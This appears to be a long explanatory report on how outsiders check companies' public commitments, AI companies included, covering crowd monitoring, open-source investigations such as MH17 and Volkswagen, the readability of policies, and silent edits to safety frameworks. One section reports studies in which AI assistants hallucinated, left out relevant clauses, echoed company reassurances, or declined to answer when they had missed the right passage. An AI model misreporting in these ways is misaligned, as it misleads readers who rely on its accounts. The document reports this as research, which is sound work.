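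The experiment shows what complaints can achieve once someone makes them. It provides much less evidence about whether people would complain unprompted, because the researchers organised the volunteers and so solved the free-rider problem. The results may also depend on officials who fear unrest, and a regulator with less to fear from an angry public might ignore a popular post.

### Do many eyes find hidden flaws?

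Anyone can read the code of open-source software, and many programmers have argued that this makes it safer. As the programmer Eric Raymond put it, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Datamation's *Does Heartbleed disprove open source is safer* discusses this claim in light of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic.

A programmer who was adding a feature made a simple mistake, forgetting to check that one value was realistic, and the colleague who reviewed the code missed it, according to CIO's *Why open source software isn't as secure as you think*. Nobody reported the bug for two years, although it affected about 18% of the world's encrypted websites, according to Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. The software seemed to work normally in ordinary use, so users had no reason to look for a bug. In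 daniel.haxx.se's *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* (2015), a developer argued that people usually find bugs when they run into a problem and get annoyed enough to trace the cause, rather than by casually reading code.

A single engineer caught a much more deliberate attack in roughly the same way in 2024. Someone had hidden a backdoor in xz, a compression tool, that could compromise remote logins to Linux computers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, was running speed tests when he noticed that logins were using too much processing power. TechSpot's *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor found in widely used* reports a delay of 600 milliseconds. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, wrote that he had seen odd symptoms for several weeks and at first suspected a problem in Debian, a version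 of Linux. He posted his findings about a month after the first infected release, and other developers quickly joined the investigation.

More people reading the code would probably not have caught the backdoor sooner. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was disguised as test files, and that people inspecting the public repository would have seen nothing wrong. The backdoor worked only in the packaged version that users downloaded. Freund found it because he noticed how the software behaved, knew how long a login should take, and could trace the cause of the delay.

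Adding readers can even make it less likely that anyone checks. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that $N$ people each gain $b$ if at least one of them checks a document, and that checking costs the person who does it $c$, which is less than $b$. Let $q$ be the chance that any one person doesn't bother. Someone who checks is sure to end up with $b - c$. Someone who doesn't still gets $b$, unless all the others skip it too, which happens with probability $q^{N-1}$. If everyone behaves alike, $q$ settles where the two choices are equally attractive:

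$$b - c = b\,(1 - q^{N-1}), \quad \text{so} \quad q^{N-1} = \frac{c}{b}.$$

The chance that nobody checks is then

$$q^N = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{N/(N-1)}.$$

If the burden of checking equals half of what each person would gain, the chance that nobody checks is 25% with two people and about 50% with 200. The earlier calculation, which gave 200 readers an 87% chance of spotting a problem, assumed that all of them would read the document. Real crowds include people who are paid to check or who enjoy it, so the model overstates the chance that nobody will. Still, giving a few people a good reason to check may achieve more than attracting another thousand potential readers.

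### Which AI commitments could ordinary people monitor?

Four conditions seem to matter: a harm that people can see, a clear standard to judge it by, a personal stake in fixing it, and an authority that responds. Olken's contrast between wages and materials is good evidence that a personal stake matters, and the Chinese experiment shows that publicity can make an authority respond. But the case for visible harm rests largely on two software stories, and none of these experiments isolated the effect of a clear standard.

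Some promises about how a model behaves come close to meeting all four conditions. If a model refuses work that the company's published policy allows, a paying customer can see the refusal, quote the rule and complain to the company, which wants to keep the customer's business. Someone who appears in a sexual deepfake has a much stronger reason to act, but may not know which company's model produced it or whether that company banned such images.

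A skipped safety test causes no visible harm, and the benefit of exposing it would be spread even more thinly than that of a better road. For commitments like safety testing, the Indonesian results favour professional auditors who can see internal records and must publish what they find. Illinois's future audits come closest to this among the state laws.

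## What can open-source investigators establish, and where do they go wrong?

Open-source investigators fall between Olken's villagers and his auditors. They can't demand internal records, but they have specialist skills and may spend months on one question. They work from material anyone can obtain, such as satellite images, company filings, videos and archived web pages. Many of their methods come from the study of wars, where investigators often can't reach the scene.

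### Tracing the launcher that shot down flight MH17

On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. Bellingcat's *MH17* (2015), a report by a collective of online researchers, traced the weapon, a Buk missile launcher, using pictures that local people had posted.

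Investigators start by collecting material. The researchers searched social media for sightings from that day and found images of a Buk on the same red trailer in several separatist-held towns. Investigators also have to archive what they find, because posts disappear. One of the report's 59 footnotes links to Google+, a social network that Google closed in 2019, so a reader now needs a saved copy to check it.

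Investigators next locate each image by matching its landmarks with maps and other pictures. Ukraine's interior ministry published a video of a Buk with one missile missing, apparently heading for the Russian border on July 18. Russia's defence ministry replied that the video was filmed in a town under Ukrainian control, citing an address on a billboard. Researchers matched the scene to a junction in separatist-held Luhansk. A resident then photographed the billboard, which did not carry that address.

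Shadows help to date an image. If an object of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $L$ on flat ground, the sun's angle above the horizon, $\theta$, satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \frac{h}{L}.$$

The shadow's direction gives the sun's compass bearing. If the place and date are known, investigators can work out the time from that bearing, which puts a photo from the town of Torez at about 12:30. But they can't use shadows to tell July 17 from July 16, because the sun follows almost the same path on both days. The times are also approximate. Dutch meteorologists estimated that the Luhansk video was filmed between 04:03 and 04:42, while the file's timestamp was 04:50, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020).

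Investigators corroborate a finding by looking for separate evidence that could contradict it. Bellingcat compared the launcher with one that Russian civilians had filmed in a military convoy in June. The rubber skirt above a Buk's tracks wears and tears in a distinctive way, and the two skirts matched except for one kink. More pictures of the Russian vehicle then showed a tear that bent its skirt outward where the kink was. Bellingcat's *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014) had linked the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade less than four months after the crash.

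Finally, investigators publish their sources and reasoning so that others can repeat the work. Russia's defence ministry had published satellite images that it said showed a launcher had left a Ukrainian base by July 17. Bellingcat found that the images showed vegetation that had been cleared weeks before they were supposedly taken. Anyone could check this against the dated pictures in Google Earth.

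The recognised standard for this kind of evidence is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley. It covers much the same steps, from online searches to the final report, and adds guidance on protecting investigators and witnesses. Its foreword explains that prosecutors must typically prove that material is authentic and account for who has handled it. Without that proof, a screenshot that persuades readers may be useless in court.

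### What the criminal case added

Police and prosecutors from five countries formed a Joint Investigation Team (JIT), which rechecked many of the open-source findings. In 2017 it received an email containing a photo of the launcher, with no date or location data. The subject line named the city of Makiivka, but when the JIT published the photo and asked for help, Bellingcat soon placed it on Illicha Avenue in Donetsk. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service told the court that the JIT had reached the same conclusion itself. In 2015, two years before the photo became public, three witnesses had also described the launcher standing in the left lane of that avenue, as it does in the photo. They can't have taken that detail from the photo.

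The JIT identified 15 distinguishing features of the launcher and looked for them in 2,481 other images of such vehicles. Only one launcher had all 15, and it belonged to the 53rd Brigade. The JIT named the brigade in May 2018, as RFE/RL reported. Bellingcat had named it three and a half years earlier.

In November 2022 the court found that a Buk missile fired from a field near the village of Pervomaiskyi had brought down the plane, and that the launcher had come from Russia. It convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth. Nobody appealed, so the judgment is final, according to Just Security's *Dutch Court in Life Sentences*.

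Public photos and satellite images helped to establish the route and the launch site. The Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) shows that the case also needed intercepted phone calls, phone mast records, missile fragments from the wreckage and testimony from a fighter who had been near the launch site. The court relied mainly on the intercepted calls to determine what each defendant had done. Bellingcat had also used some intercepts released by Ukraine's security service, so its investigation didn't rest only on what members of the public had posted. The court still could not establish who ordered the launch or why.

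Whether others could repeat an analysis also mattered. Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk, had calculated a different launch site. The Hague District Court gave the calculation no weight, partly because other experts could not reproduce it. Russian officials had also argued that the lines of perspective in one video of the launcher proved the video was fake. Several Dutch forensic experts each tried this analysis and got significantly different results, so it could not support the accusation.

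### Emissions tests and missile silos

The Volkswagen scandal began with outsiders who made their own measurements. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how much European diesel cars polluted on American roads. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for the tests, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them around California.

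On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. In a laboratory run by California's air regulator, both cars emitted no more than about half the limit. The third car exceeded the limit on the road only on hilly rural routes, which suggests that ordinary driving need not push emissions far above the limit.

Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers, and they confined their conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two with high emissions as Volkswagens. The tests revealed a gap between laboratory and road emissions but not its cause, which could have been poor design rather than deliberate deception. Regulators had to investigate further and demand an explanation before Volkswagen admitted, in September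 2015, that its software turned the full emissions controls on only during official tests. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* put the number of affected US cars at about 482,000.

Sixteen months passed between the engineers' report and the official accusation. West Virginia University acknowledged in 2019 slides that "serendipity played a major role". The test worked because it compared the cars' behavior in an official test with their behavior at other times. Outsiders can try something similar with AI models by questioning them.

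In June 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California used commercial satellite images to report about 120 apparent missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in north-western China. A month later the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, also used commercial images to report a second field near Hami. The sites formed a regular grid, and dome-shaped shelters covered many of them, as at a known Chinese missile training area. The Pentagon's report on China's military that November also described new silo fields, though some Chinese commentators suggested that Yumen was a wind farm.

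The images could show how many silos China was building, but not how many missiles it would put in them. Some analysts suggested that China might leave many silos empty, so that an attacker would waste warheads on them. The discovery was not necessarily news to governments, either. US Strategic Command responded to the second report by saying that the public had discovered what the command had been "saying all along". The researchers' main contribution may have been to give the public evidence it could check for itself.

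### How the crowd got Boston wrong

After two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit searched photos of the crowd for people with suspicious bags and cast suspicion on several innocent people. When the FBI published pictures of its two suspects, some users thought one of them looked like a university student who had been missing for a month. The claim spread quickly, some journalists repeated it, and the student's family received abusive messages. The student had nothing to do with the attack and had already died. Reddit later apologised to the family.

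The users were looking for a clue that fitted too many people. Suppose the photos show 10,000 people, including two bombers, and a clue such as a heavy backpack fits both bombers and 1% of everyone else. It would then fit about 100 innocent people, so anyone it fitted would have only about a 2% chance of being guilty. The JIT avoided this problem by requiring 15 features to match at once. Repetition made things worse in Boston, because a guess shared by a thousand people can look as if each of them has confirmed it.

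The Boston mistake is famous because it hurt a grieving family. Most failed investigations probably leave no trace, since people rarely publish a search that found nothing or a theory they abandoned. The successes in this section therefore can't show how often the methods work, just as the known frauds couldn't show how many others went undetected.

The MH17 case offers a small check on open-source findings. The JIT confirmed the locations of the Donetsk photo and the Luhansk video. The JIT, Bellingcat, the meteorologists and a blogger also separately analysed photos of the missile's smoke trail and traced it to the same area, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Closing speech day 2* (2021). But prosecutors chose these examples to explain their case, and would have had little reason to discuss open-source claims that proved wrong. A fairer test would be to give investigators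 random images whose locations are already known and count their mistakes.

Slow discoveries are also easy to overlook. Drivers had been using Volkswagens with the cheating software since the 2009 model year, about five years before the West Virginia engineers published their results.

### Estimating computing power from cooling towers

Similar methods can reveal a good deal about AI companies, because the largest data centres are too big to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images to estimate how much computing power they contain. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026), as updated on November 6, 2026, estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia housing Huawei-owned AI chips has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in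 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100 chip.

Investigators can't see the chips inside a building, so they estimate the number from how much power the building was designed to use. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the building's cooling equipment indicates that power capacity. Epoch AI combines this power estimate with company statements and information about which chips were available and how efficient they are.

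Epoch also has to judge whether each building is running. A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Epoch treats these smears, water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside as signs of activity. In March 2026 it saw a crane over one building and no vapour, and did not yet count the building as running. In May it found moving fans and parked cars, and counted the building as running.

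The total is sensitive to these judgements. It rose from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, when Epoch decided that one more building had started up. If that building were running only half the chips Epoch assumed, the total would be about 61,000. Epoch also assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, a figure reported for the whole surrounding district. The total would fall to about 64,000 if the figure for the campus were 60%, and rise to about 107,000 if every rack were in use. Readers can do these calculations themselves because Epoch publishes its assumptions.

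### Heat from the turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and applied for a permit for 15 of them. The city's mayor said publicly that only 15 were running and that the rest were in storage. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, challenged that claim by publishing thermal images taken from an aircraft. They showed 35 turbines on the site, at least 33 of which were giving off heat.

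xAI said that its temporary turbines complied with all applicable laws. County health officials had treated such turbines as exempt from permits for up to a year, and in July 2025 they approved a permit for 15. The images were strong evidence against the mayor's count, at least for the day of the flight. They could not measure the pollution or settle whether the exemption was valid, which was a legal question.

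### Why the use of a model stays hidden

Investigators can use images like these to test a company's statements about its buildings, power supply or rate of expansion, and to estimate what a site could do. At 40% of the peak speed that Epoch AI estimates, Horinger would need about 18 days to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in California's SB 53. But an image can't show whether the site was used for a training run of that size, for answering customers' questions or for hundreds of smaller experiments.

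Usage policies are harder still to check from above. A chip that helps select a military target gives off the same heat as one that helps with homework, and a single building may serve thousands of customers. ChinaTalk argues that to find out how China uses its chips, the US government would need something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, in which suppliers of computing power identify their clients. Outsiders have no such records for American AI companies, but they can collect, archive and compare the wording of the companies' policies.

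## Can people read these policies, and do summaries or AI readers help?

Anyone checking an AI company's conduct against its published rules must first read them. Most research on how long this takes, and how much people understand afterwards, concerns privacy policies. Like usage policies, these are standard texts that customers accept without negotiating.

### The cost of reading

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated how much time Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. A typical policy among 75 popular sites had about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes at 250 words per minute. The authors estimated that the average internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each policy once would take

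$$\frac{1{,}462 \times 10}{60} \approx 244 \text{ hours a year},$$

or about 40 minutes a day.

In an online test, people who skimmed a policy to answer five questions took a median of 18 to 26 minutes, depending on the policy. That is longer than most people would need to read a typical policy from start to finish. Finding the company's street address, which was always near the end, typically took about six minutes.

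Policies have since become much longer. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, collected 56,416 different policy texts from 1996 to 2021. Their average length rose from 1,146 words in 2000 to 4,191 in March 2021. Reading the policies of the same 1,462 sites would by then have taken more than 400 hours a year.

Laws meant to inform readers seem to have helped make privacy policies longer. California's main privacy law took effect in January 2020. Between December 2019 and June 2020, policies that added a mention of the law grew by an average of 1,104 words, while the others did not change significantly in length. SB 53 could also lengthen safety frameworks, since it requires companies to cover ten topics in them.

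### What a readability score measures

Length is only part of the difficulty. Researchers often score prose with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

One clause in xAI's privacy policy reads "we do not process sensitive Personal Data for the purposes of inferring characteristics". It has 13 words and 27 syllables, so its grade is

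$$0.39 \times 13 + 11.8 \times \frac{27}{13} - 15.59 \approx 14.0,$$

which corresponds to the second year of university. A plainer version might be "We do not use sensitive data about you to guess what you are like". That has 14 words but only 18 syllables, and scores about 5.0.

Some legal wording is hard to read because it covers more cases than a plainer version would. In data protection law, "processing" includes collecting, storing and sharing data as well as using it. A company could arguably keep the plainer promise while giving the data to another firm that did the guessing.

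The score also doesn't measure vagueness. A hypothetical rule such as "Do not use our models in harmful ways" would score about 2, which is meant to be a seven-year-old's reading level, but nobody could say with confidence what would break it. The rule "Customers may not use our models to select military targets without human approval" is far easier to check, even though it scores about 12, ten grades harder.

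Some regulators set minimum scores anyway. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, a related measure on which higher scores mean easier text. Wagner found that only 6.7% of privacy policies in 2021 scored above 45. A similar rule for AI usage policies would probably shorten their sentences, but a company could satisfy it by replacing precise bans with vague ones. Scores can also depend on the software, because programs count syllables and sentences differently.

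*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 74 versions of privacy policies from companies that provide large language models. The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than a 2019 average for general software and websites. Their median reading level in 2025 was grade 15.7, close to the end of a university degree. About 75% of sentences contained at least one word from a list of vague terms, such as "might" or "sometimes".

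The 54% figure depends heavily on the comparison sample. The 2019 average came from a sample that included many little-known websites, which tend to have shorter policies. Wagner's sample consisted mostly of popular sites and averaged 3,599 words in the same month. Compared with that sample, the LLM companies' policies are not unusually long. They are also not much vaguer than other policies, since Wagner found vague words in 72% of sentences in 2021.

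Tao and colleagues also excluded usage policies, so their findings apply to those only by analogy. Because a usage policy is largely a list of bans, it may well score as easier to read than a privacy policy while leaving just as much open to interpretation.

### Two readers for each set of terms

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It examines the consumer terms of six AI services, including acceptable use policies where a company had made them part of the contract. Two researchers separately read each service's terms and answered 59 questions about them, such as which uses the company prohibited and whether it could train its models on users' conversations.

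The two readers' answers differed in 86 cases. In about two-thirds of these, one reader recorded something the other did not, and in the rest they recorded different things. If each case involved a different question, the pairs disagreed on roughly a quarter of their answers.

These readers had advantages that ordinary customers lack. They had practised on other terms, and their form listed likely answers and gave examples of relevant wording. A colleague with experience of legal terms then resolved every disagreement by going back to the text with them. This suggests that the text usually settled the question and that one of the readers had overlooked or misread it. The number of mistakes may be higher than 86, because a mistake that both readers made would not show up as a disagreement.

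A lay reader working alone would presumably miss more. So someone who reads a usage policy once and finds no exception for military customers has only weak evidence that there isn't one. Having a second person read the policy independently is an easy safeguard for anyone planning to accuse a company in public.

The layout of the terms may matter too. The readers disagreed only twice about Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, the only service with all its terms in one document. They disagreed 24 times about Microsoft's Copilot, whose terms also covered other Microsoft products and were linked through a marketing page. But they disagreed only eight times about ChatGPT, whose terms are spread over several documents, and six services are too few to separate the effect of layout from that of content.

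Time is less of an obstacle here than it was for McDonald and Cranor's internet users. The six services had 21 relevant documents in total. If each were as long as the average LLM privacy policy, one person could read them all in under five hours. That is a lot to ask of a customer, but little for a journalist or researcher who covers the industry.

However, even careful readers can't learn what a company has left out. All six sets of terms warned that violations could lead to suspension or termination, but none specified which violations would lead to which penalty. The terms can also limit how outsiders check compliance. All except Google's prohibited reverse engineering and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) warns that restrictions on researchers are hidden in the fine print. A researcher who wants to test whether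 a model follows its company's policy may first have to work out whether the terms allow the test.

### Why readers misunderstand

Most people who accept terms barely read them. In one experiment, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child. According to *Demo* (2025), a paper about an AI tool for reading terms, 86% of the students spent less than a minute reading and 93% accepted.

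That experiment mainly shows that people don't read. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) also tested understanding. They showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six formats, then asked six questions about it. Parents needed at least five correct answers to pass. Those who saw the plain text spent a median of ten seconds on it, and only 17.4% passed.

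Better presentation had mixed results. Among parents who read the policy and then saw an illustrated slide summary, 41.7% passed. The increase was large but not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of formats they compared. Highlighting the key statements and explaining them in plain language raised the pass rate only to 20.8%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

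Most parents were unaware of the problem. Across all the formats, 85.4% agreed that they understood the terms. In the versions that let parents consent whatever their score, 97.3% of those who failed the quiz consented, about the same as among those who passed. Participants were only imagining that their child wanted the app, so they may have taken less care than they would in real life. Still, false confidence hinders public scrutiny, because people who believe they understand a policy have no reason to ask an expert about it.

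Experts read policies more carefully but do not always agree on what they mean. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (2015), Joel Reidenberg and colleagues asked privacy experts, graduate students and online workers to interpret the same policies. Answers differed within and between the groups, particularly on how companies share data. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (Adhikari, Das and Dewri, 2025), a survey of 109 papers, attributes much of the ambiguity to drafters who want to leave organisations some flexibility.

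Wagner describes a similar result for a widely used set of 115 policies that three legal experts labelled independently. Researchers measure such agreement with a score called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the experts agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The experts scored 0.91 on the topic they found clearest and 0.49 on the least clear. If chance alone would have produced agreement half the time, a score of 0.49 would mean that they agreed about 75% of the time.

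The experts were only identifying what each passage was about. Deciding whether a company has broken a clause is probably harder, and if independent experts disagree, the company can defend itself by choosing the reading that favors it.

Some of the difficulty is avoidable. *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) found that contracts contain unusually many rare words, passive verbs and clauses inserted into the middle of other clauses. In experiments, people remembered less of passages with these features, and the inserted clauses hurt recall most. In the invented rule "A customer whom the safety team, after a review under section 4, has warned may lose access," the reader has to remember the customer through two interruptions before learning what may happen to them. The rule would be easier to follow as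 "The safety team may warn a customer after a review under section 4. That customer may then lose access."

When a company untangles the clauses in its policy, the Flesch-Kincaid grade improves only because the sentences get shorter. The formula ignores word order, so scrambling a sentence's words would not change its score. Untangling clauses would still make the policy easier to understand without weakening any of its rules, whereas replacing legal terms with everyday ones can weaken them.

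### Labels and warning boxes

Companies could also publish a standard summary alongside the full text. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a privacy "nutrition label", a table showing what kinds of data a company collects and how it uses them. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), a study of 764 people by Kelley, Cesca and colleagues, people using standard formats like this found information faster and more accurately than people using full policies.

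The researchers had made sure that their labels were correct, but in app stores developers fill in the labels themselves. In 2023, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared the labels of 40 popular apps in Google's store with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. The comparison could not show whether the label or the policy was wrong, but a reader who trusted the label would often have expected something different from what the policy promised.

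P3P, an earlier scheme, had similar trouble. From the early 2000s, it let websites publish their privacy policies in a machine-readable format so that browsers could compare them with users' preferences. Wagner notes that many of these files contained errors that companies rarely corrected. In 2004, most ordinary privacy policies that mentioned P3P stated that they took priority over the machine-readable version.

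A table listing sensitive uses of AI and whether a company bans each one would make it quicker to compare companies. Readers would still need the full policy for definitions and exceptions. They would also need to know which applies if the table and the policy conflict. A company that gives priority to the full policy has less reason to keep its table accurate.

*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes giving sellers that reason by letting them enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if it appears in a standard "warning box". Sellers would have to leave out terms that met consumers' expectations and list the rest in order of importance to consumers.

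This would work well for terms an AI company wants to enforce against its customers, such as a right to train on their data. It would do less for the company's promises to the public. If a company quietly allowed some customers to use its models for surveillance, making that permission unenforceable would penalise the customers more than the company.

### What AI assistants get right and wrong

An AI assistant can work directly from the full text, so its user doesn't have to rely on the company's summary. *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents* (2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 100 people to read a privacy policy alone or with an assistant's help. People with the assistant answered an average of 2.6 out of three questions correctly, compared with 1.8 for those who read alone, and took 5.5 minutes rather than 15.8.

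The quiz was an easy test for the assistant because it covered data collection, data sharing and users' rights, which the researchers had designed the assistant to pick out. People also trusted the information much more with the assistant, rating their trust at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 2.8 without it. The study did not measure whether they would have noticed a wrong answer.

Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann examined the errors more closely in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2026). Twenty-two people asked an assistant 368 questions while they browsed the web. The researchers reported problems with 60 of the answers, or about 16%, in an earlier paper on the same experiment, *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025).

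Only five of the problems were hallucinations. In one, the model described external audits at PayPal that the policy did not specify. Twelve answers left out relevant information, and another twelve repeated the company's reassuring language uncritically. These two problems may be worse for someone trying to audit a company, because a reader can catch an invented audit by searching the policy but has no obvious way to notice that an answer is incomplete.

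The researchers then modified the assistant to search the policy for relevant passages before answering, and asked it 339 of the original questions again. It answered 196, 185 of them correctly, and declined to answer the other 143. None of its answers contained a hallucination.

Most of the refusals were reasonable. In 87 cases the information was not in the policy or the policy was too vague to support a reliable answer. Such refusals are useful to an auditor because they point to things the company has not clearly promised. But in 43 cases the assistant failed to find the right passage, or the question required understanding the policy as a whole. When someone asked about security, for example, it missed a passage that mentioned firewalls, encryption and access controls.

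These misses matter because auditors often want to know whether a policy contains an exception anywhere. An assistant that looks at only a few passages may find an exception, but it can't rule one out. The assistant was built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes. Auditors can reduce the risk by asking for the exact wording behind each answer and checking it against the policy. Several participants wanted a similar aid, links to the relevant sections.

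AI can also catch human mistakes. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compared people's answers about online shops' privacy policies with an LLM's. The two agreed more than 80% of the time on three of the four questions, and some of the disagreements revealed human errors. One policy spread its data retention rules across 12 sections, and the human reader recorded only the first. Pandit and colleagues' readers could have used an AI as a third reader in the same way.

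An imperfect AI assistant can save a lot of work if people check what it flags. Suppose a company's documents contain 300 clauses, three of which conflict with something else the company has published, and an assistant classifies 94% of clauses correctly. It would probably flag all three conflicts, along with about 18 harmless clauses. Most of the flags would be wrong, so publishing them unchecked would be reckless, but a person would need to examine only about 21 clauses closely instead of 300.

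Tao and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced AI features that help people search and understand their documents. These features are convenient, but a company's own model may favour the company's interpretation of an ambiguous clause. Asking a competitor's model the same question takes little effort, and if the answers differ, a person should read the clause.

### Could a few expert readers be enough?

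Perhaps most customers don't need to read or understand these documents. Some economists have argued that an "informed minority" of buyers can protect everyone else, because sellers will improve their terms if enough buyers read them and refuse to buy when they are unfair.

A simple model shows how many readers this takes. Suppose that a seller makes a profit of $m$ on each sale, that a fairer term would cost it $c$ per sale, and that a fraction $r$ of buyers read the terms and will leave without the fairer one. For each potential buyer, the seller earns $(1-r)m$ on average if it keeps the harsh term and $m-c$ if it offers the fair one. It is better off being fair when

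$$r > \frac{c}{m}.$$

If the fairer term costs a tenth of the profit on each sale, more than a tenth of buyers have to read the terms. The best-known version of the argument, by Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde in 1979, included an example in which it was enough for a third of buyers to be informed.

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Even if two in 1,000 had read it all, a seller making $50 per sale would have had reason to offer a fairer term to win their business only if the term cost less than ten cents per sale.

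In a 2009 working paper with the same title, Bakos and colleagues compared the cost of losing these readers with the cost of one real improvement, a promise of maintenance and support. They estimated that sellers would do better to lose all of these readers than to make that promise, and that this would probably remain true with 10 to 100 times as many readers. They cautioned that sellers might still treat customers fairly to protect their reputations.

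The argument is even weaker for AI usage policies. It assumes that sellers can't tell readers from non-readers and so must offer everyone the same terms. But the customers most likely to read an AI company's terms are large organisations with lawyers, and the company can negotiate separate contracts with them. A bank that objects to a clause may get it removed from its own contract while it stays in everyone else's.

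It also assumes that buyers want the protection. Many rules in a usage policy protect people who are not customers, such as those a customer might spy on or impersonate. A customer who reads a ban on surveillance carefully may be looking for a way around it. Even if every customer read the policy, the market might push the company towards weaker rules.

A few readers can still be enough to detect a problem, because only one has to notice it and tell everyone else. ToS;DR, a project that relies on volunteers, does this for ordinary websites. It grades their terms and lists potential problems in green, yellow or red, so one person's reading can serve thousands. Freiberger and colleagues point out that such projects are hard to scale up and slow to adapt, but this is less of a problem for frontier AI companies because there are so few of them.

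Expert readers would be most useful if at least two of them read each document independently and published the wording behind their conclusions, as some of the volunteers who examined OpenAI's Pentagon contract did. AI assistants could do the first pass and look for clauses the experts missed. This would be hard to keep up, because the experts would have to recheck their conclusions every time a company edited its policy.

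## Can outsiders tell when a commitment has changed?

Rechecking a document after every edit would be much less work if companies said exactly what they had changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and checks the changes against each company's own account of the revision. The accounts clearly identified only 36% of the changes that mattered.

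### How to count a silent change

Twelve developers published frameworks after the Seoul summit, and Zhu collected every public version: 43 framework files, plus nine companion documents where a company might have moved a promise. Only seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver.

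The study counts individual commitments, from firm ones ("we will") to loose ones ("we may"). For each revision, Zhu looked for every old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it elsewhere. Zhu listed new commitments separately. A change is material if it alters any of six things: what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how firmly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count. A change that makes a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another counts as a weakening.

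The next step was to read the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog (a list of what changed) or an announcement post. Meta states in its changelog that its response to a "high" risk level changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so that weakening was announced. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft mentions "adjusting the update cadence". Readers can learn from this that the timing changed but not that the discussions could become half as frequent, so the change was only partly announced. A change is silent if the company doesn't mention it in its account, even in general terms.

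Let $M$ be the number of material changes, $S$ the number that were silent and $P$ the number that were partly announced. The strict silent revision rate treats a partial announcement as silence, and the lenient rate doesn't:

$$\text{strict} = \frac{S + P}{M} = \frac{118 + 134}{392} \approx 64\%, \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{S}{M} = \frac{118}{392} \approx 30\%.$$

The 95% confidence intervals run from 59% to 69% and from 26% to 35%. The 392 changes come from eight revisions.

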